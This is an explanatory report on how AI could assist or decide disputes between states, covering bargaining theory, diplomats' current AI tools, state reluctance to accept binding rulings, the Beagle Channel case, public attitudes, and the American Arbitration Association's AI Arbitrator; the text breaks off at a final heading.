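# AI in International Dispute Resolution and the Bargaining Effects of AI Capability Gaps

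## How states settle disputes, and what AI could do at each stage

International dispute resolution is the settlement of conflicts between states without fighting. Governments can negotiate, bring in an outsider to help them find terms, or let a tribunal or court decide. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do some of this work, from preparing a negotiator's brief to ruling on a boundary. States will also differ in the quality of their AI systems or in their ability to use them. Such a difference, called a capability gap, could change what one state can get from another, whether the AI supports negotiators or armed forces.

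To judge either matter, a reader needs to know how much control governments keep under the existing methods, and why they ever fight when a settlement would have left both sides better off.

### Who proposes, who decides, who enforces

Members of the United Nations must settle their disputes peacefully, but they can choose how. Chapter VI of the UN Charter lists negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation (mediation combined with an inquiry into the facts), arbitration, judicial settlement, resort to regional bodies and "other peaceful means of their own choice". Negotiation, mediation, arbitration and judicial settlement differ mainly in who proposes terms, who decides on them and who makes the parties comply.

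In a negotiation, the parties themselves make the proposals, decide whether to accept them, and afterwards keep or break the bargain. According to the United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992), states use negotiation more often than any other method and settle most of their disputes by it, in talks that may take a few days or several decades. The United States bought the Louisiana territory from France through negotiation, without fighting, but the political scientist James Fearon notes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that threats of force in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to negotiate.

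Mediation is help from a third party that may propose terms but cannot impose them. The parties must consent to both the mediation and the mediator. India and Pakistan accepted the World Bank as mediator in their dispute over the rivers of the Indus Basin. In 1952 they agreed through the Bank to work out engineering measures to increase the region's water supply, and in 1960, after intensive negotiations by the Bank, they signed a treaty that provided for such a plan. The Bank and a group of countries signed a separate agreement to finance the works. A mediator has no general duty to see a settlement carried out, but here the outside funding gave both governments another reason to keep to the plan.

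In arbitration, the disputants agree in advance to accept a third party's decision as binding. They usually write a special agreement, called a *compromis*, which can set the question for the tribunal, the law it must apply, its procedure and how its members are chosen. Tribunals most commonly have three arbitrators. Each side appoints one, and the third is normally chosen jointly. The parties must comply with the ruling, but no police force enforces it. Argentina and Chile agreed in 1971 to arbitrate their dispute over the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. The tribunal ruled in 1977, but the two governments were still in dispute over carrying out the ruling in January 1979, when they accepted mediation by Cardinal Antonio Samoré.

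Judicial settlement also ends in a binding decision, but the court already exists when the dispute arises, with its own judges and rules. The chief example is the International Court of Justice, the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, whose judgments cannot be appealed. If the losing state does not comply, Article 94 of the Charter lets the winner turn to the Security Council, which does not have to act. A binding judgment can still leave the terms open. In 1974, after the United Kingdom and West Germany took Iceland to the Court over fishing rights, the Court directed the parties to negotiate.

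States tend to move toward binding decisions in steps. Many treaties let states turn to a third party only after negotiations have failed, and some set a deadline. Under a 1965 convention on the transit trade of land-locked states, for example, either party can demand arbitration if other efforts have not settled the dispute within nine months. Some arbitration treaties also exclude the subjects states are most likely to fight over. The United Nations handbook mentions exclusions for territorial integrity, military activities and matters within a state's exclusive jurisdiction.

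### Six roles for an AI system

An AI system could play six roles in this process, listed in the table by how much authority a government hands over. The third, an AI delegate, negotiates on behalf of one party, within that party's instructions.

| Role of the AI system | What the government gives up | Can it take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst for one side: forecasts, searches records, drafts proposals for human negotiators | No formal authority, though officials may come to lean on its judgement | Yes, at any time |
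| Mediator: carries messages and proposes terms to both sides | The secrets it chooses to disclose | It can reject the terms and leave, but cannot recall what it disclosed |
| AI delegate: makes and answers offers | The choice of each move at the table, and acceptance too if the instructions allow it | Yes, until the delegate accepts a deal on its behalf |
| Adviser to an arbitrator: summarises evidence or drafts reasons for human arbitrators | The decision itself, to the humans, and some assurance that their own judgement produced it | Only by the terms of the arbitration agreement |
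| Binding arbitrator: issues the award | The decision, to the AI system | Not lawfully, once it has consented; it can still refuse to comply and bear the consequences |
| Enforcer: detects breaches and applies penalties | The choice whether to comply | Only if the design includes a way to stop it, which weakens the enforcement |

The largest step in the table is between the delegate and the adviser to an arbitrator. A government that uses a mediator consents to the mediation and again to the terms, after reading them. Under the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, early treaties on these procedures, a mediator's proposals "have exclusively the character of advice", and the mediation ends once either party or the mediator declares that the proposals have not been accepted. A government that goes to arbitration consents only once, before it knows the ruling. An adviser to an arbitrator therefore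 ranks high even though it decides nothing. The parties have already promised to obey the outcome when it starts work, so an error in its summary of the evidence could end up in a binding award.

A government gives up less by confiding in a mediator than by accepting a ruling, but it cannot take back the information it shares. Mediation depends on confidentiality, and parties and mediators are often reluctant to put the details on record even after the talks have ended. An AI mediator would run on somebody's computers, and any record it kept of the minimum terms a government would really accept could outlast the dispute.

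Using an AI delegate would be less of a break with practice than it may sound. Governments have sometimes entrusted bilateral negotiations to people with no government post, such as former ministers and university rectors, and heads of government sometimes join only at the final stage. A cautious government could likewise let an AI delegate negotiate but sign any agreement itself. Giving the delegate power to accept terms would make negotiation faster and perhaps make the government somewhat more credible, since the other side would know that an accepted offer was final. But the government could then change its mind only by breaking an agreement.

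States would control an AI arbitrator mainly through the *compromis*, the agreement that submits their dispute to arbitration. They have used it to set the qualifications of arbitrators, provide for expert witnesses and limit the question before the tribunal, and it may even allow an appeal to an international court. States have also trusted a single decision-maker, as when Britain and Brazil named the King of Italy sole arbitrator of the boundary of British Guiana in 1901. A *compromis* could also admit an AI system as an additional expert, or let it decide one narrow question subject to human review. Because these controls are set before the award, a government that wants a safeguard against a faulty AI ruling has to think of it in advance and get the other side to agree.

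An AI enforcer would have no real human predecessor. A government can punish those who use force within its state, but on the standard view, as Fearon describes it, no agency can credibly threaten reprisal between states. The nearest existing arrangements are modest, such as a commission of experts that the parties appoint to mark out a boundary after an award. Every state today can in practice choose whether to honour or defy a settlement. The reason to want a working AI enforcer is that it would remove this choice, but a government might refuse one for the same reason.

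### Why states fight when a deal would be better

These methods are of little use unless there are terms that both sides would accept. Fearon's article gives the usual reason for thinking that such terms nearly always exist. The theory that war is a failure of bargaining grew from that article. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how widely used textbooks now present this theory in place of the older idea that war is a worthwhile means to an end.

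Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100. If they fight, each has a 0.5 probability of winning all of it, and each bears a cost of 10, win or lose. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each state. This is each state's disagreement point, which is what a party expects to get if the two reach no deal. In a military dispute, that is its expected result from fighting, less the cost. A will refuse any share below 40, and B will refuse any deal that gives A more than 60, since B would then get less than 40. The divisions that give A between 40 and 60 make up the bargaining range. They all leave both states at least as well off as war, and both do better if A's share is strictly between those limits.

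In Fearon's notation, the stake is worth 1, A wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs the two states *c*A and *c*B. War is therefore worth *p* − *c*A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*B to B, and both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. The width of this range is the total cost of the war, *c*A + *c*B, so the range exists whenever fighting has a cost. In the example, war leaves the two states 80 to share and peace leaves 100, so by settling they can also divide the 20 that war would have destroyed.

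The costs of war matter in proportion to the stake. If A and B were disputing something worth 1,000 and war still cost each of them 10, the range of settlements both would accept would run from 490 to 510. That is 2 percent of the stake instead of 20 percent, so a small misjudgement by either side could put an offer outside it.

An explanation of war therefore has to show why the states did not reach a deal that both preferred. Suppose that A holds only 30 of the 100 today. War is worth 40 to A, so A would gain by attacking, and many accounts of war stop there. But B can offer A a share of 40 and keep 60, while fighting would leave B with an expected 40. Powell analyzes a game like this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and finds that if B knows exactly how much A needs, B always does better to concede it than to fight, however large the concession. Fearon makes a similar objection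 to explaining war by anarchy, the absence of any government above states. Anarchy on its own explains why nobody stops two states from fighting, but not why they would pass up a deal that both prefer.

The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Second, the leaders are not risk-seeking, so a certain 50 is worth at least as much to them as a coin toss for 100. If they dislike risk, the range widens, because each will give up something to avoid the gamble. Third, the parties can divide the stake finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. Fearon thinks these conditions are mild and names Hitler as a possible exception to the second. Powell argues that a range exists even between risk-seeking states, provided fighting is costly.

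Fearon gives three possible reasons why bargaining fails. The first is private information, meaning facts about strength or resolve that one party knows and has reason to misstate. The other side therefore discounts what it hears and may offer too little. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later have both the power and the incentive to break it. The third is that the stakes may be indivisible, so that only a few settlements are available and all of them may fall outside the range both sides prefer to fighting.

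Fearon doubts that the indivisibility of disputed issues explains much. States can pay each other, as the United States paid for Louisiana and Alaska, or trade one issue against another. They could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts. France and Prussia went to war after a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Alternating kings would have been possible in principle, but domestic politics made it unthinkable.

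Powell argues that indivisibility is a kind of commitment problem. Suppose A and B in the running example cannot split the 100. They could toss a coin for it, and each would expect 50 from the toss, against 40 from war, so both should agree to it. But the loser of the toss then holds nothing and could still fight for an expected 40. A and B lack a way to hold the loser to the result.

The reasons matter for AI because they have different remedies. Better analysis, or a mediator that both sides trusted with their secrets, might help with private information, but neither would save a deal that one side will be able to break next year. Information problems may also fade as a war goes on. Powell cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that after a few years of fighting each side usually understands the other's capabilities and resolve quite well. If so, AI systems that improve information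 should help most before a war or early in it.

The model also treats each state as a single rational actor. Lake and Wan describe doubts about the rationality of decision-makers as the major challenge to the theory. Even fully rational leaders pose a related problem, because the person who orders a war may not bear its costs. If A's ruler felt only 2 of the 10 that war costs the country, he would hold out for 48, and the range would shrink to 48–60. If he expected the war to bring him a personal gain worth 10 after all his own costs, he would demand 60, leaving nothing to bargain over. Fearon sets this case aside but considers it very important in practice. An AI system that found a fair division of the 100 would not help much against such a ruler.

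### Moving within the range and moving the range

The range shows which deals are possible, but not which one the parties will reach. If B can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer A 40, or slightly more, and keep the rest. If A makes the offer, it will ask for 60. The order of moves alone can shift 20 points from one side to the other, and so can patience or a good guess about the other side's minimum. A capability gap in negotiation would affect where in the range the parties settle. Suppose A's AI system helps it settle at 58 when it would otherwise have accepted 50. B loses 8 but keeps 42, which is still more than it would get by fighting. As long as B correctly judges its own prospects in a war, the most it can lose to A's skill is the difference between what it would otherwise have received and its disagreement point. If A misled B about those prospects, B could give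 up more.

A capability gap in military AI would change the disagreement points. If better systems raised A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, with costs unchanged, fighting would be worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and the range would run from 50 to 70. B should now accept a deal that gives A 65, though it would have gone to war over those terms before. The range is as wide as before because the total cost of war is the same. Lake and Wan write that power in this theory "affects who gains relatively more in a settlement, but not the probability of war". That holds when the shift has already happened and both sides can see it. A shift that is still to come, or that only one side knows about, brings back the commitment and information problems.

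An outside observer may be unable to tell the two effects apart. A settlement that gives A 58 could come from a skilled negotiator working in the old range of 40 to 60, or from an ordinary one working in the new range of 50 to 70. B's remedy depends on which it is. If the range is still 40 to 60, B could get a larger share with better advisers or an AI delegate of its own. If the range has moved, even a perfect negotiator could not bring A below 50 unless B first changed what A expects from a war.

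## Whether states would let an AI decide or negotiate

Governments already use AI to prepare for negotiations, and several senior officials have described how. In nearly everything they describe, AI works as an analyst for one side, the role that gives it the least authority. Whether states would give it more depends partly on AI itself and partly on whether governments are willing to let anyone else decide their disputes. For more than a century they have had chances to hand disputes to human judges, and they have mostly kept the decision for themselves.

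### What diplomats use AI for

Kirill Dmitriev, Russian President Vladimir Putin's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation, has given one of the more explicit accounts of how AI could help draft an agreement. The Romanian news site Gândul describes him as one of the Kremlin's main channels to the American officials working on a settlement in Ukraine. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* covers his remarks at a Moscow conference in November 2026. He explained that a negotiator can ask the system what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how that text could better reflect Russia's stance and argue for its concerns. The second request makes a neutral drafting tool partisan. In the example of A and B, it is like asking for help to get 58 instead of 50, and the other side can ask its own system for the reverse.

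Dmitriev also cautioned that people must check the results every time and that leaving everything to AI would be "very dangerous for the world", as translated in Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*. He did not say whether he had used AI to prepare for negotiations himself, so his remarks are better evidence of what a senior negotiator will recommend in public than of what happened in the Ukraine talks.

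In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026), Singapore's foreign minister described an assistant he had built from open-source parts, which runs on a hobbyist's computer with eight gigabytes of memory. He was visiting 12 countries that month and needed facts about each country and the hundreds of people he would meet. The assistant searches a store of speeches and transcripts, answers him over WhatsApp, and drafts briefs, speeches and replies to parliamentary questions. He said that after three months he had "not dared to switch it off".

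Balakrishnan said of using AI that "you can delegate work – you cannot delegate accountability". His security precautions would also rule out an AI delegate, though he may not have intended this. He gives the assistant only material that is already public or that he could safely see published, so a hacker would get little more than his phone number. An AI delegate would need its government's instructions, including the worst terms the government would accept, which is the information the other side would most like to steal. A Bloomberg column in Business Standard (2026) went further than the minister, claiming that no serious diplomat, Balakrishnan included, would bet on an AI system to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine.

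The United States has spread such tools across its whole foreign ministry. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that put $18.2 million into the project, reports in *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* that an AI chat tool has reached 62,000 employees. They use it mostly for research and drafting, in a department that produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023. Users report saving an average of two hours a week. If all 62,000 did so, the total would be 124,000 hours a week, about six times the 20,000 that the fund counts across the tool's top uses, so these estimates are rough at best. Diplomats have also started to build tools more directly related to negotiation. The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) describes a six-hour event at which ten teams made training aids, including chatbots for practising negotiation.

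AI can also draft whole settlements. *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tried this for the war in Ukraine. Researchers gave language models the full texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 articles about possible talks. The models identified what past agreements had in common, listed the obstacles in Ukraine, and then wrote three agreements of increasing ambition. In the least ambitious, Russian forces leave Ukraine but Ukraine gets no security guarantees. In the second, Russia withdraws from Ukrainian territory but Ukraine does not recover all its pre-war land. The most ambitious includes a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia.

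These drafts were meant to help analysts think of options, and they might do that, but they would be odd as offers. A draft can be more or less ambitious and still fall outside the bargaining range, and Russia seems unlikely to regard a full withdrawal as the modest option. CSIS concluded that AI cannot replace the human decisions that determine war and peace.

The United Nations used AI to support its mediators in Libya during the peace process of late 2020. The UN collected and analysed the views of thousands of citizens through Remesh, a platform for large online discussions. According to Investor.bg, a Bulgarian news site, the platform ran on ordinary mobile phones and handled local dialects, which brought in people whom a conventional consultation would have missed. The mediators used the software to learn what Libyans wanted, but it did not carry proposals between the parties or suggest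 terms.

No AI system in these cases makes or accepts an offer for a government, or rules on a dispute. The closest any of them comes to a real choice is in selecting personnel. In 2025 the State Department told staff that its chatbot, StateChat, would pick the foreign service officers who sit on the boards that review promotions, according to *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (Reuters, 2025). The board members still judge their colleagues, but choosing who sits on a panel is a form of power, and states guard it closely when the panel is an arbitral tribunal.

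Researchers who want more AI in diplomacy do not currently propose giving it much more authority. *AI Powered Diplomacy* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that the State Department build negotiation modelling into its systems but predicts that, in the short term, AI will remain a tool that diplomats use. The Center is also developing such tools in its MOVE 37 project. Speakers at a panel on the project agreed that human authority should stay central, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026). Charlie Posniak, one of the project's researchers, gave three technical reasons for caution: negotiators misrepresent their positions on purpose, there is no settled measure of success for a multi-party deal, and a language model's reasoning is too opaque for anyone to take responsibility for it.

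Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, told the same panel that she would have welcomed more help during talks among 193 countries on a recommendation about AI ethics, which drew 55,000 comments. AI could have mapped each country's position. She did not want tools meant to beat the other negotiator. Dmitriev's follow-up request is for such a tool, and a government that expects its rivals to have one will find it hard to do without.

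### How far states have trusted human judges

The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if they have consented. They can consent for a single case, in a treaty, or through a declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, known as the Optional Clause. A state that makes this declaration accepts in advance the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made one.

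Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, counted 74 states that had accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Iceland became the 75th in February 2026 (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). These states make up less than 40 percent of the UN's 193 members, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

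Penny also finds at least one substantive reservation in 58 of the 74 declarations. Some reservations exclude a whole class of disputes. Bulgaria, whose declaration appears on the *Statuut van het Internationaal Gerechtshof* page of Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, amended it in 2015 to exclude the law of the sea, including maritime boundaries. Reservations work in both directions, so a state that keeps a subject away from the Court cannot use its declaration to sue others over that subject either.

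Canada broadly supports international law, but it has managed this risk by excluding some disputes from the Court's jurisdiction. In 1970 it excluded disputes over its new rules on coastal fishing and Arctic pollution. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told the House of Commons that Canada would not litigate vital issues where the law was inadequate or did not exist. In May 1994 it excluded disputes over its fisheries enforcement in part of the north-west Atlantic, two days before a controversial law on that enforcement took effect. The following March, Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into port. Spain sued, but the Court found that the 1994 exclusion left it without jurisdiction, so it never ruled on whether Canada had acted lawfully.

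In June 2023 Iran deposited its first Optional Clause declaration in more than seventy years and sued Canada the next day. Two months later Canada began to require six months' written notice before any state could bring a case against it under the Clause. Since Canada can also change or end its declaration with immediate effect, it could use those six months to leave before the case began. Penny concludes that Canada's acceptance is now compulsory in name only, and that the same is probably true of similar declarations by the United Kingdom in 2017 and Latvia in 2019.

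These exclusions and exits were not reactions to bad judging. Canada wrote its exclusions before the Court had ruled on the subjects concerned, and it tightened them when it expected to be sued. A more accurate judge would not have changed Canada's decision, and might have given a government that suspected it was in the wrong more reason to avoid the Court. States would probably respond to a standing agreement to accept an AI system's rulings with the same exclusions and exits.

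States do nonetheless send some serious disputes to binding decision. The ICOW Project's *The ICOW Territorial Claims Data Set* lists 837 territorial claims between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. In the regions where the project has also recorded how governments handled these claims, 191 claims led to 205 militarised disputes and 1,004 attempts at peaceful settlement, or about five attempts per claim. Those attempts include negotiation, mediation and binding methods. Allee and Huth (2006) count dozens of territorial disputes that governments resolved through arbitration or adjudication in the twentieth century. The two counts cover different periods, but they suggest that states settle territorial disputes by binding decision only occasionally.

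Outside territorial disputes, states seem to accept binding clauses where they could bear a loss. *Cost of Credibility*, a study of why states resist such clauses, argues that they are more likely in agreements with low stakes and where tribunals are more accurate. Of the 20 treaties in its sample with a mandatory clause, 12 were bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors and do not move borders. This suggests that states would be more willing to use an AI that had been shown to judge well, and that they would try it on low-stakes matters, such as a batch of small compensation claims or a technical question inside a larger case.

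### When the loser obeys

States comply with binding rulings more often than their reluctance to consent to them might suggest. Mitchell and Hensel find in *International institutions and compliance with agreements* that the active involvement of international institutions makes states more likely to comply with an agreement, and that the effect is strongest when the institution uses binding methods. Some of this may be due to selection, since a government that agrees to a binding ruling has usually already decided that it could accept losing.

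An exact compliance rate is hard to give. Lawyers often cite 90 percent voluntary compliance with international arbitral awards, but *Complying in the Shadow of the Award* (Rogers, Drahozal and colleagues, 2025) traces that figure more to "armchair empiricism" than to rigorous testing. The figure is also the wrong measure for disputes between states, because it counts how often the loser pays before anyone has to involve a domestic court, and no domestic court could make a state give up an island it had lost to its neighbour.

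In the example of A and B, a binding promise widens the range of awards that both sides would obey. Without one, neither has a reason to fight over an award that gives A between 40 and 60, but B should defy an award of 63, which would leave it with 37, less than it expects from fighting. Simmons's *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance* (2002) argues that a government which rejects an arbitral decision damages its reputation at home and abroad. If each side would lose 5 from that damage, both will obey any award that leaves them at least 35, and the range grows to between 35 and 65.

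The extra width depends on how much shame a state would suffer for defying the judge. A government that rejects an AI system's ruling could say that the model was biased, that someone had tampered with it, or that no machine should decide who gets a nation's land. If other states found that even partly convincing, the loss from defiance might fall from 5 to 1, and states would comply with the AI's awards only between 39 and 61. Two arbitrators of equal legal skill could then differ a good deal in which disputes they could settle.

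### The Beagle Channel

The dispute between Argentina and Chile over the Beagle Channel is a useful test of this reasoning, because the losing side defied a tribunal whose quality was hard to question. Picton, Nueva and Lennox, three small islands at the channel's eastern end, had little value as land, but whoever owned them could claim a large area of sea to the south and east. A 1971 agreement made the British Crown the formal arbitrator, under an older treaty, and had five members of the International Court of Justice judge the case. The Crown could accept or reject their decision but not alter it.

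In 1977 the judges awarded all three islands to Chile. In January 1978 Argentina, then under military rule, declared the award null and void. Direct talks failed, and by December both countries had forces in position and Argentina was preparing to invade. Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy, and the invasion did not go ahead. In January 1979 the two governments accepted papal mediation and promised not to use force.

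The mediation took almost as long as the arbitration had. The Pope put forward a proposal in December 1980, which Chile accepted and Argentina never did. The deadlock ended only after Argentina's government changed. The generals lost the Falklands war to Britain in 1982 and gave up power the next year, and the elected government that replaced them put the terms to a non-binding referendum. About four in five voters approved, and the two countries signed a treaty in November 1984. Chile kept the islands, and Argentina got most of what it cared about at sea. A United Nations digest of law of the sea cases (2006) lists both outcomes of the dispute, the 1977 arbitration and the 1984 settlement mediated by the Holy See.

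Argentina would still have rejected the Beagle Channel award if the judging had been better. The two governments had asked the judges mainly about land and a line through the channel, while much of what Argentina feared losing was ocean beyond it. A mediator could include both the land and the ocean in one deal and give each side the part it valued more. An AI arbitrator bound by the same agreement would have had to answer the same narrow question, and Argentina's generals would have found it easier to explain why they rejected the answer.

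The Pope brought pressure as well as ideas, since both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic and neither government could comfortably be seen to dismiss him. An AI mediator might have found the trade of islands for sea quickly, but it could not have supplied that pressure or hurried the change of government on which the treaty seems to have depended.

### Why a leader might want an outsider to decide

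Tribunals are risky and cannot enforce their rulings, but governments sometimes still choose them over negotiation. The best-known explanation is domestic politics. In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, Allee and Huth (2006) argue that a leader who would be punished for giving up territory voluntarily may prefer to have a court order it, which they call political cover. Across nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over territory, they find that leaders turn to legal settlement more often when they are highly accountable to a domestic opposition and when the public cares strongly about the dispute. Simmons similarly finds that governments whose domestic politics prevent them from negotiating concessions are more likely to commit to arbitration.

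Suppose that A and B could split the 100 equally. B's leader values his half at 50, but conceding the other half voluntarily would do him political damage equivalent to a loss of 12. The deal is then worth 38 to him, less than the 40 he expects from war. If a tribunal orders the same split and this reduces the political damage to 4, the deal is worth 46 and he can accept it, even though the terms have not changed.

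The evidence that leaders use arbitration for political cover is a pattern across many cases, and not everyone interprets it the same way. Prawer, in a thesis on territorial arbitration, finds that existing explanations of how states choose their methods of settling disputes do not fit the data, and argues that most arbitrations manage a conflict without resolving it. That would fit the Beagle Channel dispute, which continued for years after the award. Still, political cover is also the most promising reason for a leader to want an AI ruling, because the AI would not need to know anything the parties don't.

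It is uncertain whether an AI could supply this political cover. In its favour, a machine has no nationality and no career to advance, and a leader could present its answer as simple arithmetic. Balakrishnan's remark about accountability counts against it, since voters can blame the leader who agreed to be bound by the machine. But the same objection applies to human courts, which leaders also choose to use and which still seem to give them cover. Human courts have standing with the public, however, which an AI may lack. In the example, B's leader needs the political damage from the concession to fall below 10. If voters thought an AI ruling hardly better than a surrender, and the damage fell only from 12 to 11, the leader would still do better to fight.

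Leaders who want political cover also want some control over who provides it. Legal scholars disagree about how much control states should have if a tribunal is to be effective. Some argue that states get the best results from arbitrators appointed for a single dispute, because those arbitrators have reason to find a result both sides can accept. Permanent, independent judges may instead follow their own idea of justice, and the parties may then refuse to comply. Others argue that governments create independent courts deliberately, because a promise to obey judges they can dismiss gives the other side little assurance. Governments then limit that independence by other means, such as a say in appointments, a narrow jurisdiction and a right to leave.

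An AI arbitrator fits neither view well. Nobody can threaten its career, but it depends heavily on whoever trained it and whoever runs it. Choosing the model also means choosing the entire bench. Disputants could copy the usual three-member panel, with each side naming one model and both agreeing on the third. This would restore some of the reassurance a party gets from appointing a member itself.

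Neutrality would still be difficult. Dmitriev praised AI for "specifically Russian models", as Defence24 reports, and Putin promised at the same conference to keep developing sovereign AI technologies. A government that thinks of AI in those terms is unlikely to accept a ruling from an American or Chinese model, however well it scored in tests. Ramos also pointed out that models trained mainly in one language can misread how other cultures see a dispute. Human arbitrators have biases too, but the parties can read an arbitrator's past opinions and object to her appointment.

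People most often expect automation to save time and money, and companies have begun to let AI draft awards in small commercial disputes partly for those reasons. These savings matter less between states. Legal fees are tiny compared with the value of a boundary or the cost of a war, though they might matter to a poor state with a minor claim. Speed could help in a crisis, when a ruling within days might come before troops arrive. Yet Canada, Britain and Latvia have deliberately made cases against them slower to start. Governments often want time to prepare, to bargain, or to wait until a concession is less painful.

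States' wish to be able to withdraw is their clearest motive for rejecting an AI arbitrator. Canada's notice period works because Canada can guess how a case might go and leave in time. An AI arbitrator would make guessing much easier, and if each side could run the agreed model on the case file beforehand, it would know the award before consenting. If the model gave A 65, B would refuse to sign. If it gave A 55, both could accept, but they could also agree on 55 themselves, and a formal ruling would add only political cover and a promise that would be damaging to break. With human judges, both sides sometimes consent because each thinks it will win, which couldn't happen if both already knew the award.

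The parties could avoid this by sealing the model until both had consented, but they would then be trusting a system they had not been able to test on their own case. They could instead ask for an advisory opinion that either may reject. That would be easier to agree to, but a leader could less easily blame the AI for an unpopular outcome. Some people expect leaders to come to trust deals made by AI as the systems build up a record, and that record is most likely to begin with advisory use on minor questions.

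### What the public would accept

Political cover depends on the public accepting the decision-maker, so surveys of attitudes to AI in politics are relevant even when they don't mention foreign policy. In one of the more careful of these, an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed a representative sample of 1,850 German adults descriptions of tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising arguments, checking facts or recruiting a balanced group. Each person saw six tasks, of which three, chosen at random, were described as done by an AI system and the other three by human facilitators.

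People were less willing to take part when an AI did the work, and they expected a lower-quality discussion. The gap was smaller among those who saw AI as good for society or thought of it in human terms, and larger among those who worried about its risks. The difference is statistically significant, but with this many people each rating six tasks, even a fairly small difference would be. The result is therefore stronger evidence that using AI reduces willingness and expected quality than that it reduces them by a large amount.

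A wider survey, of 1,052 people in 68 countries, seems at first to show the opposite. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked them about AI. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 percent trusted their elected officials to do so. Thirty-eight percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. The sample averages about 15 people per country, all of them willing to join an online session, so it cannot show what people in any one country think.

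The two results may differ because the Germans compared AI with a human facilitator, whom they preferred, while the international group compared it with politicians, whom most of them did not trust. A leader who proposes AI arbitration will face both comparisons. Voters who think their own government would betray their interests might welcome AI, while those who ask why the case is not going to human judges will be making a comparison closer to the German one.

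Officials appear keener than the public, though they may not be well prepared. In a survey of 5,000 public servants, more than 90 percent saw huge possibilities for AI in the public sector, but 26 percent said they understood their own country's ethical frameworks for it. Robyn Scott, who runs a company that trains public servants, described the survey to the Belfer Center's panel, according to Digital Watch.

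None of these surveys covered war or territory, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI ruling on either. The German respondents were judging help with a discussion in which they would still have a say and nobody stood to lose anything. People can lose their homes or citizenship because of a border ruling, and its reception depends most on the public in the losing state. A more direct test would take two countries with an active territorial dispute, tell people in each that their side had lost, and randomly vary whether the decision came from an AI system, a human court or their own government's negotiators.

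## How an AI arbitrator decides a case, and how reliable it is

No government appears to have submitted a dispute with another state to an AI arbitrator. The closest working example was built for disputes over construction contracts. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private arbitrations, launched the AI Arbitrator in November 2025 with its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR). Despite its name, the system advises a human arbitrator. It writes the first draft of each award, and the human signs the final version.

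### From filing to award

At launch, the system took only low-value, two-party construction disputes with no witnesses and no complex questions of fact or law. The American Arbitration Association now also offers it for commercial disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page. Both sides must agree to use it. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the launch, reports that the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

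Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files a short description of the dispute, the amount it wants and the agreement to arbitrate, and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to accept the procedure and answer. The claimant then submits its full case, the respondent submits its own, and the claimant may reply, with ten business days for each step. The model and the human arbitrator may consider only these submissions, which can include written argument, evidence and legal authorities.

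The model summarises each side's filings, and the parties check and comment on the summaries. The software picks the human arbitrator from the Association's roster, and a party that objects on grounds such as bias gets a different one. The arbitrator edits the model's summary of the key issues, then comments on its analysis of them. The model then drafts an award with brief reasons, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. After that, the arbitrator can correct a typing error or a miscalculation but cannot reconsider the decision.

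The parties never see the model's analysis of the issues or its draft, so they can correct a wrong invoice date in the summary but cannot challenge an inference that gives the invoice too much weight. Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*, a law firm's note from before the launch, found no sign that the Association would tell the parties whether the human arbitrator had confirmed or overturned the model's decision. Without that disclosure, the parties could not tell if arbitrators were signing nearly every draft unchanged.

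It is unclear how much time this saves. The American Arbitration Association projects that a typical case of this kind will take 30 to 45 days instead of the current 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 percent, according to Akin Gump. But its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* claims, from early testing, that cases finish only 20 to 25 percent faster, at a cost at least 35 percent lower. If the parties use all their time, the deadlines in the rules add up to about nine weeks, even without the feedback stage, so a case can finish in 30 days only if the parties file early.

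Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, four months after the launch. The early figures were therefore projections and test results, and they covered only time and money, not how often the model's draft was right.

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) are selling Arbitrus, a fully automated private arbitrator. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, they say it performs just as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a case from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

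### Choosing the model means choosing the arbitrator

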